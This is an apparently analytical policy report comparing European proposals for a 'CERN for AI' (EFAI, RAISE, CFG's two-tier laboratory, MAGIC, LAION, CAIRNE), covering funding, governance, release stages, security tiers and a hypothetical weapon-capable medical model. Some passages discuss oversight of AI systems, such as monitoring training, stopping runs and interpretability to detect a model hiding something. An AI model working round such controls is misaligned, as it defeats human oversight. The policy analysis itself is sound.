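The Commission's October 2025 AI in Science Strategy is closer to the research council that von der Leyen proposed in 2024. ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?* put the combined budget for this strategy and another for industry and public services at more than €1 billion.

The science strategy includes RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe. In October 2026 Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and several others made the first pledges to it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors can offer models, computing time, data, software licences or training, and must show lasting support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. A biologist who gets free use of an advanced model can do better work this year, but if she builds her methods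 around a model that Google lends her, she depends on Google as much as before.

In November the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) won a Commission competition to pilot a "virtual institute" under RAISE. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) reports that it links research centres in 17 countries. CERN and its three sister organisations had recommended a federation of centres to the Commission in 2025, so the design has respectable scientific support, but it is nearly the opposite of the single site CAIRNE proposed.

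### A year of computing for EUROPA

Of the four programmes, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge comes closest to producing what LAION petitioned for, a large European model that anyone can use. The EUROPA consortium has up to a year of computing time to train it. By the earlier estimate, that is enough for a mixture of experts but probably not for a model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters at every step.

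However, the Grand Challenge is a prize, while LAION wanted a permanent facility. If EUROPA succeeds, Europe will have one open model that will gradually become outdated, and the consortium will have no guaranteed computing time to build a successor. The model will also compete with Chinese models that people can already download. EUROPA could publish its weights along with its training data and code, which researchers can't get for most of those Chinese models.

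### CAIRNE's complaint

In February 2026, Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of taking a widely supported idea and "altering its meaning to suit something else". They saw nothing of CERN's model in the gigafactories or the science programme. They described the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers and the programme as largely a bundle of funding calls under Horizon Europe, the EU's ordinary research fund.

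They are right about the label, because a gigafactory has at most one of CAIRNE's six attributes, the large budget, and two thirds of that is supposed to come from investors who could still back out. The Commission could better defend its programmes as parts of a larger scheme, like the one in CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*. In that scheme, the gigafactories would supply the computers, a separate EU strategy would supply data, and RAISE would coordinate the scientists. A new laboratory would do the research that needs a single team, especially work that could have military or criminal uses.

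CERN also relies on outside institutions for much of its work, including the universities that help build its detectors. But it had its own laboratory from the beginning, while the European scheme had none when CAIRNE wrote its complaint. The seven states behind EFAI now say they will build one.

### Who pays for EFAI and what it will study

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission at a technology summit in Paris. According to the Élysée, the laboratory is for projects that take too long for venture capital and need too much computing power and engineering for a university.

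It is supposed to look beyond large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote for a French news site, gives the example of world models, which are models of the physical world. Such a model predicts what will happen next in a scene, such as where a cup will land if somebody pushes it off a table. A household robot needs to make predictions like this. Contucci and Parisi also wanted a European centre to look for unconventional methods, and a modest laboratory has a better chance of succeeding at that than at training the largest language model. It will still have competitors, since Google DeepMind and other companies are building world models too.

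The founders expect to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. They include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours on public computers each year for five years.

If the €800 million is part of the €1 billion, companies will provide up to four fifths of the cash. The computing time would be worth €200 million a year at an illustrative price of €2 an hour, more than the €160 million a year from the companies. Cash and computing together would give the laboratory roughly €400 million a year, a little under a third of what CERN's members pay CERN. But the computing hours are only planned for now, and governments can cut them more quietly than a cash contribution.

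EFAI is a non-profit, so no shareholder can collect a dividend, but its donors can still have preferences. AMD, for instance, competes with Nvidia and would gain if a prominent laboratory wrote its software for AMD's chips. OpenAI, which also began as a non-profit laboratory, shows that the form need not be permanent.

The Élysée describes EFAI's work as open science, but the founders also want it to lead to new European technology companies. These aims can conflict. If EFAI publishes a promising method immediately, Google gets it on the same day as a new company in Helsinki, but giving the Finnish company a head start would make the science less open. The term "open science" doesn't specify how much EFAI will share, because a laboratory can publish its papers and still keep its models' weights private.

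### An older plan under a new name

In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative. It was to be a non-profit with public and private funding, open to other states. CFG praised the plan and expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. EFAI has the same three initiators among its founders, the same legal character and matching initials, so it is very probably the same project, enlarged from two countries to seven. If so, it started at least eight months late.

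The name no longer includes the word "frontier". The 2025 plan promised the best-funded non-profit frontier initiative in the world and models that would "push the frontiers of AI". Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* still describes the laboratory as working on frontier models and reports that it is expected to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027.

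The new name seems more accurate, given EFAI's budget. CFG cites an estimate by Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI has about a billion euros in cash for five years. It is unlikely to reach the frontier with the same methods as the companies, but it could do so by inventing better ones, which is its declared purpose.

### What 100 million GPU hours would buy

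A year has 8,760 hours, so the planned computing time equals the following number of chips running without a pause:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

That is about a ninth of the 100,000 accelerators in LAION's petition. This comparison counts chips one for one, but LAION was asking for 2023 chips, and the newest ones do several times as much work in an hour. If all of EFAI's hours were on chips three times as fast, its 11,400 would do the work of about 34,000 of LAION's, or a third of the request. But some of Europe's public machines use older chips. JUPITER's are from the generation Nvidia was selling in 2023, so a ninth is about right for hours on JUPITER. The value of the contribution therefore depends on which machines the seven states offer.

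At the chip speed assumed earlier, 400 trillion operations a second, a year's allotment comes to:

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about seven times the computation used to train GPT-4 and four times the estimate for the larger version of EUROPA's model. EFAI would pass MAGIC's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. These comparisons assume that the laboratory uses all its computation for one training run. A laboratory looking for new methods would more likely run many experiments. If it divided its computation equally among a hundred projects, each would get a million GPU hours a year, equivalent to about 114 chips running continuously.

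The computing hours for EFAI are equivalent to 11,400 chips, or nearly half of JUPITER. National governments control much of the time on such computers, and their own universities use it. Unless the seven states buy new machines, a climate scientist in Jülich or a physicist in Bologna may have to wait longer for computing time.

### EFAI against CAIRNE's list

The founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which at least three EU states can run a digital project together. The Élysée reports that the Commission will speed up its approval. The 2022 EU decision that created EDICs requires member states to hold a majority of the votes in the consortium's assembly, and the assembly must publish its decisions. The Commission attends without a vote but can veto decisions about work that central EU programmes help fund.

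| CAIRNE's attribute | How EFAI compares |
| --- | --- |
| A treaty between governments | No. A consortium under existing EU law |
| Independence, with public money only | No. Companies are paying, and the Commission may have a partial veto |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each state | The legal form does not require it |
| Large, stable, long-term funding | Partly. Pledges for five years, at well below CERN's level |
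| One site | Partly. One laboratory, using public computers elsewhere |
| Scientists who return home | Uncertain. The aim is to keep talent in Europe and create companies |

EFAI does not fully match any of the six proposals, but it is much closer to what CAIRNE wants than a gigafactory is. It is meant to employ scientists who work together on research that states have chosen to support. Its rule on publishing the assembly's decisions goes further than anything in the LAION, CAIRNE or MAGIC plans. If EFAI keeps to its timetable, it will open about a year and a half after it was announced, sooner than a treaty organisation could. CERN's treaty alone took almost three years.

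The weakest point is what happens after the five-year pledges end. Five years is longer than one generation of chips but shorter than two. CERN's treaty has no end date, although a member can leave by giving notice. EFAI's private partners will want to know by about 2031 what they got for €800 million, which is early because the research was supposed to take too long for venture capital to fund.

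Scientists have at least some say in EFAI. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) lists Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member of its advisory committee. IDEAS is also the only Polish partner in ELAI, so the laboratory and the virtual institute are already connected. But advisers can be ignored, and CAIRNE wants a scientific delegate from each state on the governing body.

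### EFAI against the safety proposals

Safety advocates want a joint project to have protection against theft, rules about what to release, and a way to stop dangerous work, none of which are on CAIRNE's list.

The plan to use public computers creates a risk of theft because thousands of outside researchers log in to EuroHPC's machines over the internet. MAGIC's designers wanted isolated machines in a guarded building. EFAI could reserve a separate part of a public computer for sensitive work, but it would have to share control with the centre that runs the machine. CFG made security one of its five conditions for the Frontier AI Initiative because it expected research on more reliable AI to attract spies and thieves. It also expected the laboratory to take on "security-sensitive and dual-use work", which is hard to combine with a general promise of openness.

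An EDIC cannot ban a company in California or Paris from training a model; such a ban would need a separate law. The seven states would have some control over EFAI itself, because a training run stops when the computer's owner withdraws the machine time. This resembles the shutdown switches in MacAskill's plan but would be slower, since a government might need weeks to cancel a computing grant through its usual procedures.

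These gaps probably won't matter much for the first few years. EFAI's models are unlikely to be more dangerous than the ones that anybody can already download, and MAGIC's level of security would be an expensive way to protect them. But the gaps would matter if EFAI found a much more efficient way to train AI and published it as open science, because companies with fifty times as many chips could be using it within months. Existing safety tests might also be unsuitable, since many of them score a language model's answers to questions, and a model that steers a robot may not give any answers.

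EFAI therefore needs a rule about publishing methods sooner than one about publishing weights. The consortium's statutes are the natural place for it, and could keep publication as the default while requiring a short safety review, with a fixed deadline, before EFAI releases a method that greatly reduces the cost of training powerful models.

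## Whether one institution could serve both purposes

The Brussels think tank CFG had already proposed publication rules for a much larger laboratory than EFAI. *Building CERN for AI*, by CFG's Petropoulos and colleagues, describes an institution that would publish useful models for companies and universities and restrict access to dangerous ones. The proposal is the fullest attempt so far to meet the aims of both public-interest and safety advocates in one institution.

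### An open laboratory with a locked wing

The laboratory's mission would be "to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up applications that benefit society. Petropoulos and colleagues divide the work into four kinds of programme. Foundational programmes would study how models work and how to set firm limits on their behaviour. Scaling programmes would use the most promising methods to build large models. Applied programmes would turn those models into tools, such as a system for balancing a power grid that runs entirely on renewable energy. Hardware programmes would develop more efficient chips, or chips that help inspectors check how people use them.

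CFG would reserve at least 25 percent of the laboratory's computing and staff spending for foundational research, because the money might otherwise go to work that brings quick results. A quarter of the 400,000 accelerators in CFG's budget is 100,000, as many as LAION wanted for its whole facility. But research on making chatbots invent fewer facts would also count towards the 25 percent, so safety advocates who fear losing control of AI would want part of that share reserved for research on preventing it.

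Each programme would last five to seven years, under a director with wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. New directors would first have three months to refine their plans and defend them before managers and independent experts. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow much of this from ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet. They think the laboratory could justify its cost even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals.

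The managers would then put each programme in one of two security tiers. Universities and companies in several countries would usually carry out the lower-tier programmes, while a closed team at the central site would almost always carry out the upper-tier ones. Many countries could therefore host some of the research without having access to the most sensitive part.

CFG's 2024 report defines the tiers with a five-level security scale from RAND, an American think tank. The lower tier would be at levels 1 and 2, which stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. The upper tier would be at levels 3 and 4, which could probably resist criminal gangs, disloyal employees and most routine operations by the best state hackers. Level 5 is meant to resist attacks on which a state might spend $1 billion. That is about 3 percent of what CFG's laboratory would cost in its first three years, so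 a rival government might consider the theft worth the money. CFG accepts that the upper tier may eventually need level 5.

### Three ways to release a model

The laboratory would have three ways to release its most advanced models:

1. It publishes the weights, and anyone can download them.
2. It licenses the weights to qualified companies, which help pay for the research and build products on the model.
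3. It keeps the weights and runs the model itself, and customers send it requests.

Petropoulos and colleagues expect the laboratory to begin with the first and move towards the third as its models become more dangerous. A small company might download the early models for free but have to rent the later ones. The laboratory could also relax the limits on a model, for instance by publishing weights it had previously licensed. It could not reimpose those limits after publishing the weights because, as Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can contain a model after its release.

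A later paper from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) suggests similar rules for open models in general. *Can open weight models ever be safe* raises the possibility that only verified users could obtain some weights, and only for approved purposes. A hospital might then run a powerful model on its own computers without the public being able to download it. In another paper, CFG says government AI safety institutes should lead in deciding how much risk is too much. That would improve on the blueprint, in which the laboratory's managers help write the safety rules for their own models.

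### Politicians with votes and experts without

Each member state would appoint one political representative to the laboratory's main board. The Commission might also have a seat and break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that votes could depend partly on how much each state paid, and that major decisions could require a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director and approve important decisions on releasing models, but leave daily work to the managers.

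Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would audit the safety rules and recommend how widely to release each model. CAIRNE would give scientists a seat beside the politicians, as CERN does. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to keep scientists off the main board because they think AI is too political for a neutral-looking board. They expect such a board would invite covert influence.

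The founding members would come from 33 eligible countries: the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to upper-tier models. Partial members could use cloud services and take part in less sensitive research. A state that passed secret technology to outsiders could lose its vote, then its access, and finally its membership.

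### A model that could help make a weapon

Suppose the laboratory trains a large model for medical research. In a test, the model gives a person with no training in biology serious help in making a biological weapon. It is also the laboratory's best model for finding new drugs, so hospitals and companies in every member state want it.

The table shows what would happen under four designs. LAION's column draws on its petition on openPetition, CAIRNE's on the article by Hoos and Irgens, and MAGIC's on the paper by Hausenloy and colleagues.

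| | LAION | CAIRNE | CFG | MAGIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who finds out? | The safety laboratories, if they test the model. **Not settled:** whether they must | **Not settled** | Staff who test models against danger thresholds. **Not settled:** the thresholds | Staff who watch the training |
| Who decides? | **Not settled.** Elected institutions oversee the facility | Probably the states' delegates. **Not settled:** their powers over releases | The states' representatives, on expert advice. **Not settled:** the majority they need | **Not settled** |
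| What does the laboratory release? | The weights, by default. **Not settled:** any exception | **Not settled** | Licensed weights or a service. **Not settled:** which | Nothing until somebody has verified that it is safe |
| What do members get? | The same as everyone else | **Not settled** | Access for full members with good enough security | A share of the safe results. **Not settled:** how large |

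LAION's petition does not require every model to pass through the secured laboratories, so LAION might publish a model before discovering that it is dangerous. Outside researchers or a terrorist might then discover the danger. Hoos and Irgens describe how to found and govern a laboratory but do not discuss dangerous models. One of their six attributes, that scientists return home, would make a secret harder to keep, since visitors who had worked on a dangerous model would soon be back at their own universities and companies.

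CFG's laboratory would test its models against thresholds in a Safety and Security Framework, which the managers and the Scaling and Deployment Board would write. Petropoulos and colleagues use synthetic biology as their example of an ability that should bring closer monitoring and tighter security. But the managers assign a programme to a tier before its work begins. They might put a medical model in the lower tier because they thought it was harmless, and several partner universities could have copies of the weights before a tester noticed the problem. Moving the programme to the upper tier would not get those copies back. As with LAION's secured laboratories, the remedy would be to start every large model in the upper tier, though the partners would then have to wait for each one.

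MAGIC would probably find the danger earliest, because its staff would monitor training throughout and could stop it.

CFG's plan is the clearest about how to decide what to do next, but its voting rule could still cause trouble. If the 33 founders split half of the votes equally and the other half in proportion to their payments, three states that each paid 20 percent of the costs would together have 34.5 percent of the votes. That would be enough to block any decision that needs two thirds, so they could prevent a model's publication if publishing needs that majority, or force it if withholding does. Petropoulos and colleagues want the board to approve important releases, which suggests that a divided board would leave the model unpublished. The founding rules should state this default plainly, because some members will have a lot of money at stake.

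LAION would put the weights online by default. It also wants the results of safety research to be open to society at large, and if its staff followed that rule literally, they would publish the questions that produced the dangerous answers. If the founders of CAIRNE's laboratory copied CERN's treaty word for word, they would be legally required to make the results of the laboratory's work "generally available". Hoos and Irgens do not include that rule among their six attributes, so the founders could leave it out if they noticed the problem before signing.

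CFG's laboratory could license its model to partner companies or offer it through its own service. The service is safer for this model, because the laboratory could block questions about weapons, look for suspicious users and correct mistakes. Under a licence, every partner company would have a copy to protect, and one careless company could lose it. Petropoulos and colleagues want the companies to be "qualified" but do not set a security level for them.

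A small full member would pay for access to upper-tier models, but CFG's 2024 report also requires governments to meet strict cybersecurity standards before they can see sensitive research. If the member's government did not meet them, its hospitals could probably still use these models through the laboratory's service, but its scientists could not study the weights.

Governments would also want to know about the danger itself, so that they could watch for suspicious orders of biological materials or stockpile medicines. CFG's 2024 report proposes a unit called RAID (Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure) to analyse threats from the laboratory's models and those of other developers, and to warn the relevant national authorities. It would be independent of regulators, so companies would have less to fear from reporting a problem. Under MAGIC, the same warning would first have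 to pass a review with no deadline, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not say whether anybody would tell health ministries.

### What both sides would gain from sharing

Both groups need large computers and people who can run them. According to CFG's 2024 report, mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, seems to need a great deal of computing power to progress further. A public laboratory that trained open models could lend its chips between training runs to interpretability researchers, who would also have access to the models' weights and training data.

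The two tiers could share less than this suggests, because secret weights would not be safe on a computer open to outside users. The laboratory would need separate secure machines, or would have to disconnect and clean part of the shared system before each sensitive project. The two tiers could still share buildings, electricity, purchasing and engineers.

They would also share many research questions. A doctor wants to know why a model recommended a drug, and a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is hiding something. Better interpretability would help both. CFG adds an economic argument, citing a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are about a quarter more likely to adopt it. This is weak evidence that trust leads to adoption, because an organisation may come to trust AI after using it successfully.

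The best shared project would be a model that anyone could download but not turn into a weapon. The Centre for Future Generations wants funding for two methods that might make this possible: machine unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, and tamper-resistant training, which tries to keep a model's safeguards working after someone fine-tunes it. If both worked, the laboratory could remove knowledge of weapons from its medical model before publishing it. But the centre's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options from 2026, describes tamper-resistant training as technically unproven. A laboratory can research it but should not promise its members open models on the assumption that it will succeed.

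Accountability is another reason to combine the two. A board that answers for both the benefits and the dangers of a model has to compare them. A laboratory may take too many risks if it is judged only on how many people use its models, or publish nothing if it is judged only on avoiding accidents. The board will also make the comparison more honestly if the voters who pay for the laboratory can read it. Petropoulos and colleagues want public safety assessments, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure of what models can do, including models still in training.

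### How success would make the laboratory less open

The difficulty of serving both purposes grows as the laboratory's models become more capable. Its early models would probably be safe to publish because they could do little that existing models could not. Its members would most want its most capable models, but those would also be the most likely to need a licence or a secure facility. Brundage wants a CERN for AI to become the leading developer over time. If it did, its best models might be available only through an API, and LAION based its campaign on the dangers of depending on an API.

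A public API would still be better than a private one in some respects. The laboratory could give universities free access and guarantee to keep each model version running for, say, five years, which would address Schuhmann's complaint that companies change their models overnight. But it could also cut off a researcher, and nobody outside the laboratory could inspect the model's internals to see how it worked. LAION's supporters, who asked for independence, would still depend on a supplier, though a fairer one.

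The restrictions could end once other developers had published an equally capable model. Scientists would then get the laboratory's models, with their data and code, several months late. That delay would be tolerable for most research but frustrating for a company competing with Google.

The laboratory's funders would find delay hardest to accept. CFG wants it to strengthen Europe's economy "from day one", and expects some of the money to come from companies that would benefit. Drug manufacturers that had helped pay for the medical model would press for access to it, as would finance ministers who had promised growth. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes EFAI as combining public computing with private investment, so EFAI will face a smaller version of this pressure. CFG hopes that non-profit status will protect the laboratory from the pressure on commercial developers to "release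 or perish". Non-profit status will help, but private donors and governments can still decline to renew their support.

CFG's release stages create another financial temptation. The laboratory earns money from a model only if it licenses it or runs it as a service, not if it gives it away or locks it up. Petropoulos and colleagues say that income from the service could exceed the cost of the research. The managers would therefore have a reason to find a model too dangerous to publish but safe enough to sell. That judgment might be right for many models, but outsiders would have trouble telling when it was. The founders could remove most of the temptation by sending this income to the member states and giving the laboratory a fixed budget.

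CFG's proposal would be much easier to combine with the public-interest proposals than MAGIC would, because it does not call for exclusivity, whereas MAGIC's cap would outlaw large models at other public laboratories. A monopoly would also conflict with public-interest advocates' aim of relying less on a few developers, since it would leave them completely dependent on one.

### Two laboratories instead of one

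Governments could instead found an open public laboratory and a separate safety laboratory that built no frontier models. The open laboratory would train models and publish them with their data and code. The safety laboratory would test both those models and the companies' models, and would study how to control them. It would sell nothing and have no incentive to pass a model.

Chatham House points out that a CERN-like body for studying frontier AI safety would need privileged, structured access to the companies' best models. European governments have little power to make foreign companies grant that access.

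Governments do, however, have complete power over the public laboratory they pay for. Its founding rules could forbid it to publish a large model until the safety laboratory had approved the release. With the medical model, the safety laboratory would find the danger and block publication of the weights, and the open laboratory would offer a restricted service or train a safer version. Governments could start this without waiting for an agreement with any company, and could then ask companies to accept a procedure that a public developer was already following.

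Two laboratories would duplicate some resources, since both would need secure computers and expert staff. The safety laboratory might also become too cautious, because people would blame it for an attack but rarely for a drug discovered two years late. A deadline for its decisions and a published explanation of each refusal would limit that risk. The member states could hear appeals.

Some safety advocates think even a separate laboratory would not address the main problem. In *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant predicts that without a pause in frontier development, a CERN for AI would become another developer, two or three generations behind. The participant thinks the bottleneck is enforcement rather than research, so a centre without legal powers would not change the companies' incentives. The participant is right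 about the companies, but that does not make research a distraction, because inspectors need tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and somebody has to invent them. Governments could fund this research while they negotiated over inspections.

### Opening now and closing later

A third design is a laboratory that begins open and closes parts of its work when its models reach an agreed level of danger. CFG's Responsible Governance Plan, proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues, contains the beginnings of such a rule. The founders would decide in advance which events should change how the laboratory is run. If its models gained extreme abilities with both civilian and military uses, for example, it might introduce security clearances, stricter vetting and more centralised decisions.

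The rule suits governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those that expect it to take decades can have an open laboratory in the meantime, and those that expect it next year know what will happen if they are right. Governments can also agree on the rule more easily before they know which country's preferred project it will close.

An open laboratory cannot be made secure quickly. Building a protected data centre takes years, and by then hundreds of visiting scientists may have worked with the models. Some staff would fail the new background checks or resign because they had joined to do open science. The founders would therefore have to build the secure wing at the start and leave much of it idle, even though finance ministers dislike funding unused facilities.

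The rule also has to take effect before a dangerous model exists. One way is to test each model several times during training and set the threshold with a safety margin, because abilities can rise quickly between tests. As a hypothetical example, if experts thought that a score of 80 on some biology test meant a model could seriously help a novice, the laboratory might close a project at 60.

A laboratory some way behind the frontier would have better warning of dangerous capabilities. If the companies' latest models had just become dangerous in biology, the laboratory could expect the same of its own models when they reached a similar level, and move the next training run into the secure wing. This depends on the companies testing honestly and publishing the results, or on a body such as AISI doing so for them. A laboratory at the frontier would have no more advanced models to learn from,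 so it would need the secure wing from the start and would end up much like CFG's two-tier design.

Of the three designs, the separate safety laboratory with power over public releases looks the most dependable, because managers would not have to judge a model that could fund their next project. CFG's single laboratory would be cheaper and would keep researchers closer together. It could gain much of the same protection if an outside safety institute, rather than its own managers, decided each model's tier. Either design would benefit from a closing rule.

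### CFG's lower expectations in 2026

The Centre for Future Generations has become less hopeful about competing with the companies. In 2025 it wanted the laboratory to be able one day to work responsibly on the world's most advanced AI systems. By 2026 it thought Europe could not gather enough money, computers and people in time, and so was unlikely to match the models of the best-funded American and Chinese developers. The Centre acknowledged that some assumptions behind the blueprint had "since evolved".

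CFG still supports a CERN for AI. The laboratory would look for new routes to trustworthy AI, develop safety methods that other developers could use, and apply AI to problems such as pandemics and climate change. CFG has added Japan and South Korea to the partners it would invite from the start. It still insists on large-scale computing, partly because scientists need it to understand other developers' frontier models.

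The lower ambition makes the two purposes easier to combine. A laboratory whose models are less capable than the companies' will seldom have to choose between publishing a uniquely valuable model and withholding a uniquely dangerous one. It can be open most of the time and still do useful safety research, but its members will have to get the best models elsewhere.

CFG's priorities also suggest that the purposes can be separated, since safety research need not wait for the new laboratory. Its researchers rated twenty policies by urgency. They put a CERN for AI in the second of three categories and rated its difficulty as high. They rated investment in basic safety research as very urgent and easy to implement, and would send some of that money through existing European research funds and an international project led by Britain's AISI.

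*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of independent experts finished in September, concentrates on securing guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. It also considers building frontier AI in Europe, but gives this less attention. Guaranteed access could give a German hospital a better model sooner than any public laboratory could. But it would depend on a foreign government and company keeping their word, which Hoos and Irgens want Europe to stop relying on.

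### Which demands are compatible

Public-interest and safety advocates disagree less about having a shared laboratory than about openly releasing the weights of the most capable models and banning such models outside the laboratory. The table compares four public-interest demands with three safety arrangements.

| Public-interest demand | Separate safety laboratory that must approve public releases | Staged release | MAGIC's monopoly |
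| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shared centre for research across all of AI, as CLAIRE proposed in 2018 | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible if the centre trains below the cap |
| Open models that stay behind the frontier | Compatible if the models pass the tests | Compatible if the models stay below the danger thresholds | Compatible only below the cap |
| Open weights for models as good as the best, as LAION proposed | Incompatible once the best models are dangerous | Incompatible once the best models are dangerous | Incompatible |
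| European control of advanced models, without a promise that anyone can download them | Compatible | Compatible | Incompatible, unless a share in a world body counts as control |

LAION's demand is hard to meet in every column because its petition promises both that the models will match the best and that everyone will have the weights. Under a staged system, its supporters could have either one. Those who care most about open weights could accept models that are a year or two old, while those who care most about having the best models could accept using them through a public service with guaranteed terms.

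Safety advocates have a similar choice. They can have tests before release, secure buildings and a power to stop dangerous training while other public laboratories continue to operate. But MAGIC's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent open public laboratories from thriving, though a much higher cap would not.
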